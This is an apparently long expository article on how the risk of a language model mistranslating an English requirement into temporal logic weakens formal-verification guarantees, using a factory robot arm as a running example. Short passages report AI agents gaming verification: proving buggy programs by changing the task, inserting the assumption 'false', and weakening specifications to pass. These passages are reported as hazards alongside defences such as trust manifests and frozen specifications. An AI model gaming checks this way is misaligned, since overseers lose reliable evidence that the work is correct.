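# How the chance of a mistranslated specification should lower confidence in a formal guarantee

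## What a formal guarantee promises, and where translation enters

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, chip or controller has a stated property. Engineers use it when testing isn't enough, because a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody thought to try. A program does the checking. It is either a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, or a proof assistant, which checks a proof step by step.

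Such a tool checks a description of the system against a *formal specification*, a requirement written in a language with exact mathematical meaning so that a machine can process it. A person or, now often, a language model writes the specification, normally by translating a sentence from ordinary language. If the model mistranslates the sentence, the tool can still produce a valid proof, but of the wrong property. How far should that possibility lower confidence in the guarantee?

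### From intent to a running machine

A robot arm in a fenced factory cell might have this safety requirement: "If a person enters the cell, the arm stops and stays stopped until reset."

The *intent* is what the plant's engineers want the arm to do, whether or not the sentence fully expresses it. For instance, they may want a technician to be able to run the arm slowly from inside the cell, which the sentence forbids. People, not machines, compare the sentence with the intent, by reading it back to each other and arguing about it.

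Next, the *translator*, which is the language model together with its prompts and filters, turns the sentence into a formula. Software can confirm that the formula is grammatical and doesn't contradict itself, but neither check tests whether it has the intended meaning. Lahiri (2024) notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that checking a program against a specification is a mechanical problem, while no algorithm can establish that a specification matches what the user wanted, because the user's intent is informal. A *mistranslation* is a well-formed formula that does not mean what the requirement was meant to say.

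The engineers also need a model of the system, a mathematical description of the controller, the arm and the sensors as a set of states and the moves between them. They then prove that the model satisfies the formula, which is the only step a machine checks completely. Finally, the physical arm has to behave like the model. Verified compilers and tests help to show that it does, but nobody can prove that a technician will fit the sensor the right way up.

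The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave this last part a tidy form. A requirement R concerns the surroundings of the machine, in this case people and moving metal. The controller never detects a person, only a signal from (say) a light beam across the doorway. So Jackson keeps the word "specification" for a statement S about the signals that the machine and its surroundings share, and adds an assertion E about how the surroundings behave: anyone who enters breaks the beam, and cutting the drive halts the arm. The engineer's job is then to show

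E, S ⊢ R

that is, R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the world. If a person can crawl under the beam, E is false, and the controller can satisfy S on every run while somebody gets hurt.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, turns the same separation into four checks: whether the program satisfies its specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements assuming the stated facts about the surroundings, whether anyone missed a requirement, and whether anyone missed a relevant fact. Easterbrook regards the first check as entirely objective and a candidate for automation when the specification is precise and the computer is known. A formal guarantee covers only that first check, but readers tend to think it covers all four.

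### One requirement, four formulas

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, next or until something else happens. In its most common version, linear temporal logic, a run of the system is an endless sequence of steps, and a formula is true or false of a run. The system satisfies the formula if it is true of every run that the model allows. Four operators are enough for the arm:

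- `G(x)`, *always*: x holds now and at every later step.
- `F(x)`, *eventually*: x holds now or at some later step.
- `x U y`, *until*: y holds now or later, and x holds at every step before that.
- `x W y`, *weak until*: the same, except that y may never come, in which case x holds forever.

With `->` for "if ... then", the requirement and three ways of getting it wrong look like this.

| Formula | Kind | Where it departs from the requirement |
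|---|---|---|
| `G(enter -> (stop W reset))` | right | nowhere |
| `G(enter -> F stop)` | too weak | also true of an arm that swings on for ten minutes, pauses for one step and starts again |
| `G(enter -> (stop U reset))` | too strong | false of a safe arm that stops and stays stopped because nobody ever presses reset |
| `G(enter -> (stop W reset))`, where `enter` can never be true in the model | vacuous | true whatever the arm does |

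Even the right formula depends on two assumptions. It requires the arm to be stopped in the same step in which a person enters, so a step must be long enough for the brakes to work. The formula is also true if somebody presses reset in that step, even if the arm is still moving. We assume that the cell prevents this with a reset button that works only when the doorway is clear.

In the vacuous case, the formula is correct and the mistake is in the definition of `enter`. Suppose the translator defines `enter` as "the beam is broken while the arm has power", and in the model a broken beam cuts the power within the same step. The two conditions never hold together, so `enter` is never true and the "if" never applies. Suppose also that the power returns as soon as the beam clears. A person steps through the doorway, the beam clears behind them, and the arm starts moving with the person inside.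 The model checker reports success, even though "stays stopped until reset" was meant to prevent exactly this accident.

Hardware engineers have known about vacuous passes for decades. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never produces a request. They cite IBM researchers who found in the 1990s that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. That figure comes from chip designs and long predates language models, so it doesn't estimate how often a translator produces a specification that passes vacuously. The same pattern appears in *LASA* (2025), a paper on using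 a language model to write hardware properties.

To catch the arm's vacuous formula, an engineer can replace the part after the arrow with "false" and run the checker again. The new formula, `G(enter -> false)`, means that nobody ever enters. If the model satisfies it too, the original formula passed vacuously, because its condition was never met. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run a vacuity check as standard, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task.

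The too-weak formula passes this test even though it is the wrong formula. In its model people do enter and the arm does stop, so every part of the formula is exercised.

### Why the errors are not equally dangerous

When a translation is too weak or vacuous, the tool reports success, so nobody has a reason to check the translation again. The guarantee holds for the translated specification, but it doesn't rule out runs that cause harm. This false assurance is the main worry about machine-translated specifications.

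A formula that is too strong is usually easy to notice, because the checker returns a counterexample, a concrete run in which the formula is false. In one such run, a person enters, the arm stops, and nobody presses reset. An engineer reads it, sees nothing wrong with the arm's behavior, and looks for the error in the formula, which takes an afternoon. If the proof succeeds, the intended, weaker property also holds, since any run that satisfies `stop U reset` also satisfies `stop W reset`.

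The too-strong formula is still only mostly harmless. Suppose the controller can issue the reset signal itself. A programmer (or a coding agent) told to make the proof pass could add an automatic reset after thirty seconds, and the arm would then restart beside the person. The right formula is also true of that arm, because neither formula specifies who issues the reset, but only the too-strong one gives someone a reason to add the automatic reset.

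People can't reliably catch a too-weak specification by reading it. Lahiri examined specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. GPT-4 had written one of them for a program that finds the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats, and human reviewers had labelled it "strong". Lahiri took a test case whose right answer was [4, 5] and swapped in wrong answers to see whether the verifier would reject them. It accepted [4] alone and [5] alone. The specification never required *all* the shared elements to be in the result, so an empty list would satisfy it on any input. Of the 64 specifications the tool could handle, at least two more labelled "strong" had the same sort of gap. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the reviewers' failure to notice the gap is a more lasting finding than the model's mistake.

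Writing temporal logic is hard for people as well. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which students and researchers translated short English sentences into formulas. The study began after a research talk in which a roboticist introduced the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Students got 47% of their answers wrong. Researchers who had met the logic before got 28% wrong, though that figure rests on only 58 answers from 29 people. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". For the arm, that gives `enter -> (stop W reset)`, which applies only if somebody enters at the very first step of the run. It places no requirement on the arm when a person walks in later, so it is far too weak. Participants were better at reading formulas than writing them, but half of one student group confused "until" with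 "weak until", which is the difference between the arm's too-strong formula and the right one.

Some of the answers marked wrong in that study were reasonable readings of the English. When asked to formalise "Blue will turn on", some students wrote that the light is off now and on later, but the researchers had meant only that it is on now or later. An error count always depends on a *reference formula*, which the test's makers take to be correct. This formula is a proxy for the intended meaning, which nobody can check directly.

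### Wrong requirement or wrong translation

On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their cockpit displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace the blackout to a monitor that watched for a faulty data bus. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of bad data, and responded by resetting the bus. It did what its designers required, even though the plane really was rolling that fast.

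A flawless translator would not have helped with the roll-rate limit, because it would have faithfully translated a bad requirement. The arm's requirement, "stays stopped until reset", is sound, but translating it as `F stop` loses its meaning. The two faults need different remedies. Comparing a translator's output with reference formulas can reveal a wrong translation, but not a mistaken roll-rate limit, since the reference formula would contain the same limit.

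The border between them is unclear when the words allow two readings. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants [1, 3, 4], with every copy of the repeated number removed. If the translator picks the reading the user didn't intend, that is a mistranslation under the definition above, even though the sentence permits it, because the specification is judged against what the requirement was meant to say. Only the user can confirm which reading was intended.

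### Uncertainty in the world and about it

Estimating the chance of a mistranslation involves two kinds of uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby explain with a coin. Nobody can predict the next toss, even if the coin is known to be fair. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. We may also not know whether the coin is fair, which is *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. It shrinks as we toss the coin and count the heads.

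They apply the idea to software by treating a program as a random draw from all the programs that its development process might have produced. The chance that the drawn program contains a fault is aleatory, while an assessor's uncertainty about that chance is epistemic.

A language model fits this description quite literally. Suppose it translates the arm sentence a thousand times, with some randomness in its output, and gets 30 of the formulas wrong. The error rate, 3% in this example, is a fact about the model and the sentence. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is 3% or 8% is epistemic, and more trials reduce it, provided that someone can tell the right formulas from the wrong ones.

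The plant, though, installs one formula, which is either right or wrong, and proving the theorem again doesn't change which. The engineer's remaining doubt comes entirely from not knowing whether the formula is right. An error rate from other translations can inform that doubt, but someone has to argue that the rate applies to the sentence this formula translates.

### Why the question has grown

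For most of the history of formal verification, the proof took the most work, and the experts who spent months on it had plenty of time to notice an odd specification. That safeguard is disappearing because models now write the code, the proofs and the specifications, and, as Lahiri observes in *Intent Formalization*, many developers accept the code with little or no review. *The Specification Spectrum* calls the result "specification inversion", meaning that the demand for absolute precision moves from the program to the specification, which for a messy real application can be longer and harder to write than the program.

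*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested an AI agent on 206 small Python programs, half of them correct and half with known bugs, each with a property to prove. Given a verifier and no other constraints, the agent produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. Since a buggy program does not have the property, those proofs must have relied on a program, property or environment that had changed in translation. A second set-up split the work into stages and stopped the agent from altering the task midway. It gave a verdict on only 128 of the programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most of its errors arose because the model had wrongly formalised assumptions about the inputs.

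People who take mistranslation seriously disagree about how to handle it. Some assign it a probability and count that against a budget for the total risk. Others assign no number and put the specification in the *trusted base*, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the guarantee to hold of the real system. People who write *assurance cases*, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system has a critical property such as safety, can record the possible mistranslation as a *defeater*, a reason for doubt that stays open until someone removes it or knowingly accepts it. Another approach is to test the translator on examples with known right answers and derive a bound on its error rate. Some deny that anyone can estimate the probability at all.

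## Giving mistranslation a probability and a budget

Regulators usually state safety requirements for critical systems as probabilities, but a proof doesn't come with one. In civil aviation, a software failure that would bring down an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the service life of all the aircraft of one type. Rushby (2009) calculates the allowed probability in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ flight hours. If such a failure can arise in a hundred ways, each can have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

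Nobody can test software to that standard, because the tests would take 114,000 years. In practice, testing can only demonstrate a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴. The aviation guidelines therefore demand more checks on software whose failure would be more dangerous. In the version that Rushby discusses, software at the 10⁻⁷ level has to meet 65 objectives and software at the 10⁻⁹ level has to meet 66. It is unclear why one more objective should make failures a hundred times rarer.

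Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, proposed an answer in 2000 and later developed it with the computer scientist John Rushby. In their view, extra checks raise the probability that the software will never fail. An assessor can estimate that probability and use it in the safety calculation. A possible mistranslation is one of the things that lower it.

### Perfect and correct

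Littlewood and Rushby call software *perfect* if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. Software is *correct* if it meets its specification. The monitor that blanked the displays on Flight 903 was correct but imperfect because its requirement was wrong. Software can also violate a minor clause of its specification and still be perfect, provided the violation never causes a critical failure.

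The *probability of imperfection* is the probability that the system can ever fail, counting a wrong requirement as a fault. Suppose someone proves that the robot arm's controller satisfies the too-weak formula `G(enter -> F stop)`, but the controller restarts the arm while a technician is inside. The controller is imperfect even though it satisfies the formula.

Few programs are candidates for perfection. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two cases in which a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible. In one, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it thoroughly. In the other, the claim covers only a particular kind of failure, which a proof or rigorous checks rule out. A controller that stops a mechanical arm when somebody breaks a light beam plausibly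 qualifies, but word processors and telephone exchanges don't.

### From imperfection to failure

Call each occasion on which the system has to act a *demand*. For the arm, a demand is a person entering the cell. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand splits into two parts, by the ordinary formula for total probability:

P(fail) = P(fail | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fail | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

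Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. That leaves

P(fail) = P(fail | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

where the inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. An assessor who believes that the controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect can therefore claim that it fails on at most 1 entry in 1,000, without knowing anything about what the fault might be.

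Replacing "perfect" with "has a valid proof" invalidates the derivation. As Littlewood and Rushby point out, a proved system can still fail if its specification is flawed, so the first product would no longer be zero. In their scheme, a proof is evidence that lowers P(imperfect), and doubt about the translation limits the reduction.

Using P(imperfect) alone sets P(fail | imperfect) to 1, which assumes that an imperfect arm fails every time anyone walks in. Rushby calls this very conservative. In *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?* (V&V is verification and validation), Rushby notes that most reliability work makes the opposite simplification, assuming the software is imperfect and estimating only how often it fails.

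Over a long service life, the cautious choice costs less than it seems to. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of getting through n independent demands without a failure as

P(survive n) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is P(fail | imperfect). As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. Bertolino and Strigini work out what this means for an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights. A failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, far below anything that testing can demonstrate, gives only a 70% chance that no aircraft of the type ever suffers the failure. At 10⁻⁶ the chance is about 3%. But if an assessor can justify 90% confidence that the fault doesn't exist, the chance of survival is at least 90% for any number of flights.

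### Wrong specifications that do no harm

Estimating the first factor, instead of setting it to 1, accounts for the many wrong specifications that cause no harm. A wrong specification can be harmless for two separate reasons.

One is that the system may be perfect anyway. Other people have found flaws in several of Rushby's own formal specifications, but none of the flaws invalidated the theorems, because a flaw puts a proof in doubt only if the proof uses the flawed part. In the factory, a programmer who has read the English sentence may write a controller that stays stopped until reset, even though `G(enter -> F stop)` doesn't require it. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls such a specification "functional but partial". The dangerous case is what Zhao calls a common cause fault, in which the program and the specification contain the same mistake,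 so the proof succeeds even though the program is wrong. A language model would produce this kind of fault if it misread the sentence once and then wrote both the controller and the formula from that misreading.

The other reason is that an imperfect system may fail only rarely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the arm's formula is wrong, that one wrong formula in ten hides a dangerous controller, and that a dangerous controller fails on one entry in a hundred. The chance that the arm is imperfect is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it fails on any one entry is 1 in 100,000. (These figures are invented, and multiplying averages like this assumes that the assessor's beliefs about the factors are independent.) Over 10,000 entries, though, a dangerous controller is practically certain to fail at least once. The lifetime risk therefore goes back up to 1 in 1,000, which is lower than the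 1% chance of a wrong formula only because most wrong formulas don't hide a dangerous controller.

Some faults make failure likely or even certain. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and that the Space Shuttle's first software had a start-up bug with a probability above 1 in 100, although both projects had aimed at very high reliability. An assessor who wants to use a small value for P(fail | imperfect) therefore needs evidence for it. Even one realistic test helps, because it would expose a fault like Ariane's.

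Strigini (2025) puts the whole discount into one line:

90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

An assessor has an argument that the failure probability is 10⁻⁷, is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and expects a failure probability of about 10⁻² if it isn't. The assessor's overall estimate should then be about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the argument's figure. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that the argument is unsound, so lowering the 10⁻⁷ would barely change the total.

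### Rushby's hazards and their ranking

To estimate the probability that formally verified software is imperfect, Rushby goes through the ways a proof can mislead. The three main hazards are wrong requirements, wrong or incomplete formalization, and an unsound verification tool.

According to Rushby, wrong requirements appear to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The sum leaves them out because the software for which anyone would claim perfection is small, typically a monitor or a backup, and its requirements come straight from the assurance case for the whole system, so an error in them would undermine much more than one proof. The risk is still there, and Littlewood and Rushby give it its own term, C. The total probability of failure is then C + (1 − C) × D, where D covers the design of the particular system. British assessors commonly refuse to believe any figure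 better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, which Littlewood and Rushby interpret as a judgment that some doubt about C always remains. For the arm, C covers whether "stays stopped until reset" is what the plant needs, and D covers whether the formula means the same thing as that sentence.

Formalization can go wrong even when the requirements are right. If the formal statements contradict each other, a prover can derive anything from them. Engineers can rule this out by presenting a concrete structure in which all the statements hold, so Rushby drops inconsistency from the list of hazards. Rushby ranks a consistent but wrong specification as the greatest hazard.

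The ranking is based on personal experience, with some outside support. When researchers first mechanically analysed a number of specifications in Z, a formal notation that engineers had mostly used on paper, they found flaws in most. Rushby compares a specification that no tool has analysed to a program that nobody has run, and thinks the specification is less likely to be right because engineers have better intuitions about programs. Zhao cites a 1991 experiment in which a reversed sign in one equation of a formal specification got through careful review and into the test phase.

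Rushby's remedy is to *challenge* the specification. An engineer can try to prove something that ought to follow from it, look for a counterexample to something false, or run the specification on examples if the notation allows. For example, `G(enter -> F stop)` allows a run in which a technician enters, the arm pauses for one step, and the arm then restarts without a reset. Testing the formula against this run with the checker would reveal the mistranslation, but only if somebody thinks of the pause.

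Incompleteness comes next in the ranking. A proof may cover the algorithm but not the code that runs, two tools may interpret the same notation differently, or the mathematics may treat a square root as exact when the processor rounds it. Rushby recommends thorough tests on the real platform, including tests that a tool generates from the most detailed specification.

Unsound tools are a distant third, although non-specialists tend to worry about them most. All the major provers have had bugs, but Rushby knew of no case in which a false theorem had come into use. Some provers also have a very small core. HOL Light's is about 400 lines long, and a strengthened version of HOL Light has proved it sound.

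Rushby suggests a target probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴ for the verified half of a two-channel system. Most of that budget should go to wrong formalization and incompleteness, with a small share for the tools. Rushby believes that, after thorough challenges, an assessor could plausibly assign about 10⁻⁴ to errors in the formal statements, a similar figure to incompleteness, and 10⁻⁵ or less to the prover. These add up to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target, but Rushby offers them only as orders of magnitude.

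These figures are one expert's judgment, unsupported by data, about small specifications that skilled people write by hand and then try hard to break. Littlewood and Rushby later treat values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ as credible for the verified channel as a whole, and use 10⁻² in their worked example because nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

### The same budget with a machine translator

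Now suppose that a language model translates the arm's requirement, that it gets 1% of such sentences wrong, and that nobody challenges the result. Everything else is the same as in Rushby's account.

| Source of imperfection | Human-written and challenged | Machine-translated, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formalization | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Incomplete analysis | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Unsound prover | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
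| Total (upper limit) | 0.021% | 1.011% |

The total rises almost fiftyfold, and mistranslation accounts for 99% of the new total. A flawless prover would lower it from 1.011% to 1.010%. Also closing every gap between the model and the running code would lower it to 1.000%. A plant should therefore spend nearly all of its budget for this guarantee on getting the formula right.

To get back to Rushby's 10⁻⁴, the engineers would need challenges that catch 99 of every 100 mistranslations. Discounting harmless errors helps, but not enough. If only one wrong formula in ten lets a dangerous controller pass verification, the translation term falls to 10⁻³, still ten times the allowance for incompleteness.

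One percent is also a generous assumption. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), language models usually produce formulas with valid syntax but do much worse at getting the meaning right. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes a human analysis of 50 specifications that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from a requirement together with a faulty program. The analysts judged only 14 correct, 9 wrong, 11 weak and 14 "misled", presumably by the program, and left 2 unclassified. Faulty code makes the task unusually hard, so 28% isn't a typical success rate. A fair estimate requires testing the translator on the kind of requirement it will be given. Still, we can't apply Rushby's 10⁻⁴ to a model-written specification just because it uses the same notation.

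### What a clean record adds

Once the arm is running, each safe entry is a little more evidence that the controller is perfect. This evidence is especially useful against mistranslation because it doesn't depend on the specification. An arm that hits someone has failed even if it satisfies the formula, so operation tests the controller against the intent.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect, but it normally requires a *prior*, which here means how probable the assessor considered every possible failure rate before seeing the record. Few people could defend a prior that detailed. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst answer.

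In Zhao's version, the assessor states a prior probability of perfection θ, and a probability x that the failure rate is at least y. After n demands without a failure, the probability of perfection is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − x − θ) + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

The three terms in the denominator correspond to three explanations of the clean record. The system may be perfect. It may have a failure rate so close to zero that n demands would never expose it, and the worst case assigns the leftover doubt, 1 − x − θ, to this explanation. Or it may have a failure rate of y and have avoided failure by chance, which becomes less plausible with every demand.

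If θ = 0.9 and the assessor is sure that an imperfect controller would fail at least once in 1,000 entries (x = 0.1, y = 0.001), then 1,000 clean entries raise the probability of perfection from 0.9 to 0.961. If the assessor assigns only half of the doubt to failure rates that high (x = 0.05) and can't exclude much rarer failures, the probability rises only to 0.929. No number of clean entries can raise it above 0.947, because no record can distinguish a perfect controller from one that fails once in a trillion entries. Zhao doesn't think it reasonable to exclude these rare failures, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

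That distinction may not matter to the plant's operators, because a fault that nobody will ever meet is harmless and they need to know whether the next year will be as safe as the last. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, calculate this directly. The worst case for their forecast is a fault of middling frequency, since a frequent one would already have caused a failure and an extremely rare one will hardly matter. In their example of a safety system in a fleet of cars, a prior probability of perfection of only 0.5 and one year without a failure support a chance of more than 80% that the same fleet gets through another year without one. With a prior of 0.9, the chance is more than 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give a rule of thumb that, with 95% prior confidence that a system has no critical faults,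 n hours without a failure make about 10n more such hours likely.

Rushby and colleagues think aviation already works this way implicitly. An aircraft type may make 10⁸ flights or more in its lifetime, but only about a thousand before certification. The early evidence has to support only the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. A factory could do the same by running one robot arm behind extra guards before installing twenty.

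Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, so the worst-case prior for the claim that a system will survive next year isn't the worst-case prior for the claim that it is perfect. They also warn that the usual formulas treat demands as independent, and that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably. Independence could easily fail for the arm. If technicians nearly always enter during scheduled maintenance, when the arm is idle, a thousand clean entries provide very little evidence about what happens when someone walks in while it is moving.

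### The objection that the figures are subjective

Rushby's 10⁻⁴ is a degree of belief, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Strigini and Povyakalo, who are sympathetic to the approach, observe that people judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few systems and hardly ever learns a system's true failure rate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopted a method for quantifying confidence mainly for its comparative judgments, acknowledging that it might not give an absolute probability.

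Rushby replies that, without any figures, most people in the field carried on as before, even though they already knew about the hazards. Those on the list are much the same as the ones in an attack on formal verification that the philosopher James Fetzer had published more than twenty years earlier. Rushby thinks that a probability of imperfection allows a measured response, between heroic efforts to eliminate every hazard and ignoring them. Engineers can reduce each hazard until it matches the risk they have accepted for the whole system.

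For the robot arm, this reply is convincing about where to spend effort, because the estimates can be off by a large factor without changing the decision. If the translator's error rate were 0.2% instead of 1%, the translation term would still be twenty times the allowance for incompleteness, and the plant would still work on the formula first.

The reply is a much weaker defence of the total. The decision to let an arm with a budget of 10⁻⁴ run beside people depends on the figure being roughly right, and nobody has a record of past assessments to compare it with. Rushby and colleagues proposed starting one by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed a given group of checks might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements, and by looking at how many such systems had run for years without a failure. A language model's error rate is easier to study than a human specifier's,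 because the model can translate thousands of requirements in an afternoon. However, some critics deny that any count of past errors gives a probability for the next formula.

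## Listing what must be trusted instead of putting a number on it

An engineer who distrusts figures like Rushby's 10⁻⁴ can instead publish a list of what must be trusted, called the trusted base. The guarantee for the robot arm is then conditional. If the formula, the system model, the proof checker and a few other things are right, the arm stops when a person enters and stays stopped until reset. On this view, an honest guarantee consists of the proved statement and its trusted base, and any probability added to them is a guess.

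### How checking shortens the list

In a proof assistant, the code that searches for a proof may be huge, but a small *kernel* checks every step of any proof it finds. A bug in the search code can make the assistant miss a proof, but it can't make a sound kernel accept an invalid one. The trusted base therefore includes the kernel but not the search code.

*Certificates* extend this idea to automatic solvers. To check whether any run of the arm breaks the formula, a model checker can turn the question into a large logical puzzle and pass it to a solver. If the puzzle has a solution, the solver returns it, and anyone can check it. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no solution exists, that result alone gives people nothing to check.

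*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) illustrates certificate checking with four statements: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". A certificate that they can't all be true takes two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, "x or y" would require y to be true and "x or not y" would require y to be false. But if x is true, "not x or y" requires y to be true and "not x or not y" requires y to be false. A checker only has to follow such steps, not find them, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

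The precaution is worth taking because Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in five solvers, including the widely used z3. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, including checkers for certificates of this kind. The checkers certified all 3,726 answers that z3 gave during the verification of 20 Rust packages, so nobody has to trust z3 for those answers. A human reviews about 5,100 lines of specification, compared with the more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle (a proof assistant) and Rust that the agents wrote.

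### Why the specification stays on it

Some specifications don't have to be trusted, because combining proofs removes them from the final theorem. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved that a processor design obeys a contract of about 700 lines, which describes what each instruction does and what its timing may reveal. On its own, that theorem is only as good as the contract. But they also used the same contract to prove that an encryption program doesn't leak its secrets through timing. Joining the two proofs gives a theorem about the program running on that processor, which no longer mentions the contract. A mistake in the contract can't make this theorem false, because the program's proof assumes only what was proved about the processor.

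The model checker proves that the controller satisfies the arm's formula, but no proof can show that the formula matches the English sentence it was translated from. Verifying the compiler, the processor and the checker removes them from the list of what must be trusted, but the formula stays on it.

One defect Philipp found was in a new solver called Sundance, which ignored commands that withdraw an earlier assumption and so solved a different problem from the one in its input file. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the resulting certificate, because it was a valid proof about the problem Sundance had read. The remedy is to have the checker read the input file itself, using a trusted parser. Misreading an English sentence causes the same failure, but no such parser exists for ordinary English.

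### The robot arm's list

| Item | What has to be right | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | it kept the meaning of the sentence | its error rate on similar sentences |
| Formula | it is true of exactly the runs that the engineers would accept | sample runs, consequences that ought to follow, review by a person |
| Meaning of each proposition | `enter`, `stop` and `reset` are true exactly when a person enters, the arm is still and someone presses the button | vacuity check, comparison with sensor logs |
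| System model | every run of the real arm is also a run of the model | recorded runs of the arm, each checked against the model |
| Proof checker | it accepts no false theorem | small kernel, certificates, a second checker |
| Compiler | the machine code does what the source code describes | a verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code itself |
| Hardware | the processor, sensors and brakes work as described | a proof of the processor design, bench tests, maintenance records |

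The translator is on the list only because someone relies on it for the formula. If engineers could confirm the formula independently, they could ignore the translator's reliability, just as Philipp ignores z3's. But nobody has a certificate for a translation from English. If a person reads and approves the formula, that reader must be trusted instead, and both students and researchers often misjudge such formulas.

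The evidence for the next two items comes from the factory. An engineer can walk through the doorway fifty times and check that `enter` becomes true in the log each time. This test would expose the faulty definition of `enter` that made the proof vacuous, though it wouldn't reveal a wrong formula. In the model, leaving out a run of the real arm is worse than including extra runs, because a missing run can hide an accident, while extra runs may produce false alarms.

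Mathematical evidence is strongest near the bottom of the table. Lau and colleagues' combined proof concerns the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. It still depends on the Rocq proof assistant's kernel, a model of the outside world, and a 200-line program that prints the processor design in a standard hardware language. The proof covers the processor design but not any particular chip, and the only evidence for the brakes is testing.

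### Manifests and frozen specifications

Philipp attaches a *trust manifest* to everything the agents produce. It lists each unproved assumption that a proof uses, each trusted parser, each routine that prints a verdict and each tool whose output nobody checks, with a justification for every entry. This guards against an agent inserting the assumption "false", from which anything follows, so that the verifier accepts any program. A model in an earlier project learned to do this. To catch it, a separate tool searches the code for unproved assumptions and fails if they differ from those in the manifest.

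The agents could also cheat by weakening the specification. Philipp's answer is to freeze each specification after review, after which software refuses edits from any agent working to satisfy it. An agent that thinks the specification is unworkable can report the problem with evidence, but it can't edit the specification.

Freezing a specification protects its *integrity* (nobody has changed it since the review) but doesn't ensure its *correctness* (it was right to begin with). If a coding agent can't prove `G(enter -> (stop W reset))`, a freeze prevents the agent from replacing it with `G(enter -> F stop)`. But if the translator wrote `F stop` in the first place and the reviewer missed it, the freeze preserves the mistake.

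Engineers can demonstrate integrity by comparing files. Philipp states that correctness can't be proved and relies on review and testing instead. One specification describes a logic language that has an established solver. The agents compared the specification's results with the solver's on 958 small programs and found no disagreement. The robot arm has no such solver, so the engineers can only check its specification against their own opinions about sample runs.

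Reviewers found more problems in one specification, which defined the meaning of an intermediate language inside Verus, a verifier for Rust. The specification went through six reviews before the freeze and failed four of them, although the project's own validation tool had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer built a complete false proof that the system reported as certified. If Philipp had frozen the specification after one review, it would have been wrong despite its perfect integrity.

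### Taking the list back to the sentence

In *Natural Language Specifications in Proof Assistants* (2022), the computer scientists Colin Gordon and Sergey Matskevich tried to make the English sentence part of the proof. They built a translator without machine learning, because learned translators leave no record that anyone can audit. It uses a *categorial grammar*, in which a dictionary gives each word a grammatical role and a meaning, and a few rules combine neighbouring words. In "four is even", the word "is" takes a noun on its left and an adjective on its right, and applies the adjective to the noun to produce the formal statement `even 4`. The proof assistant stores the whole derivation, so an independent checker can retrace how each word contributed.

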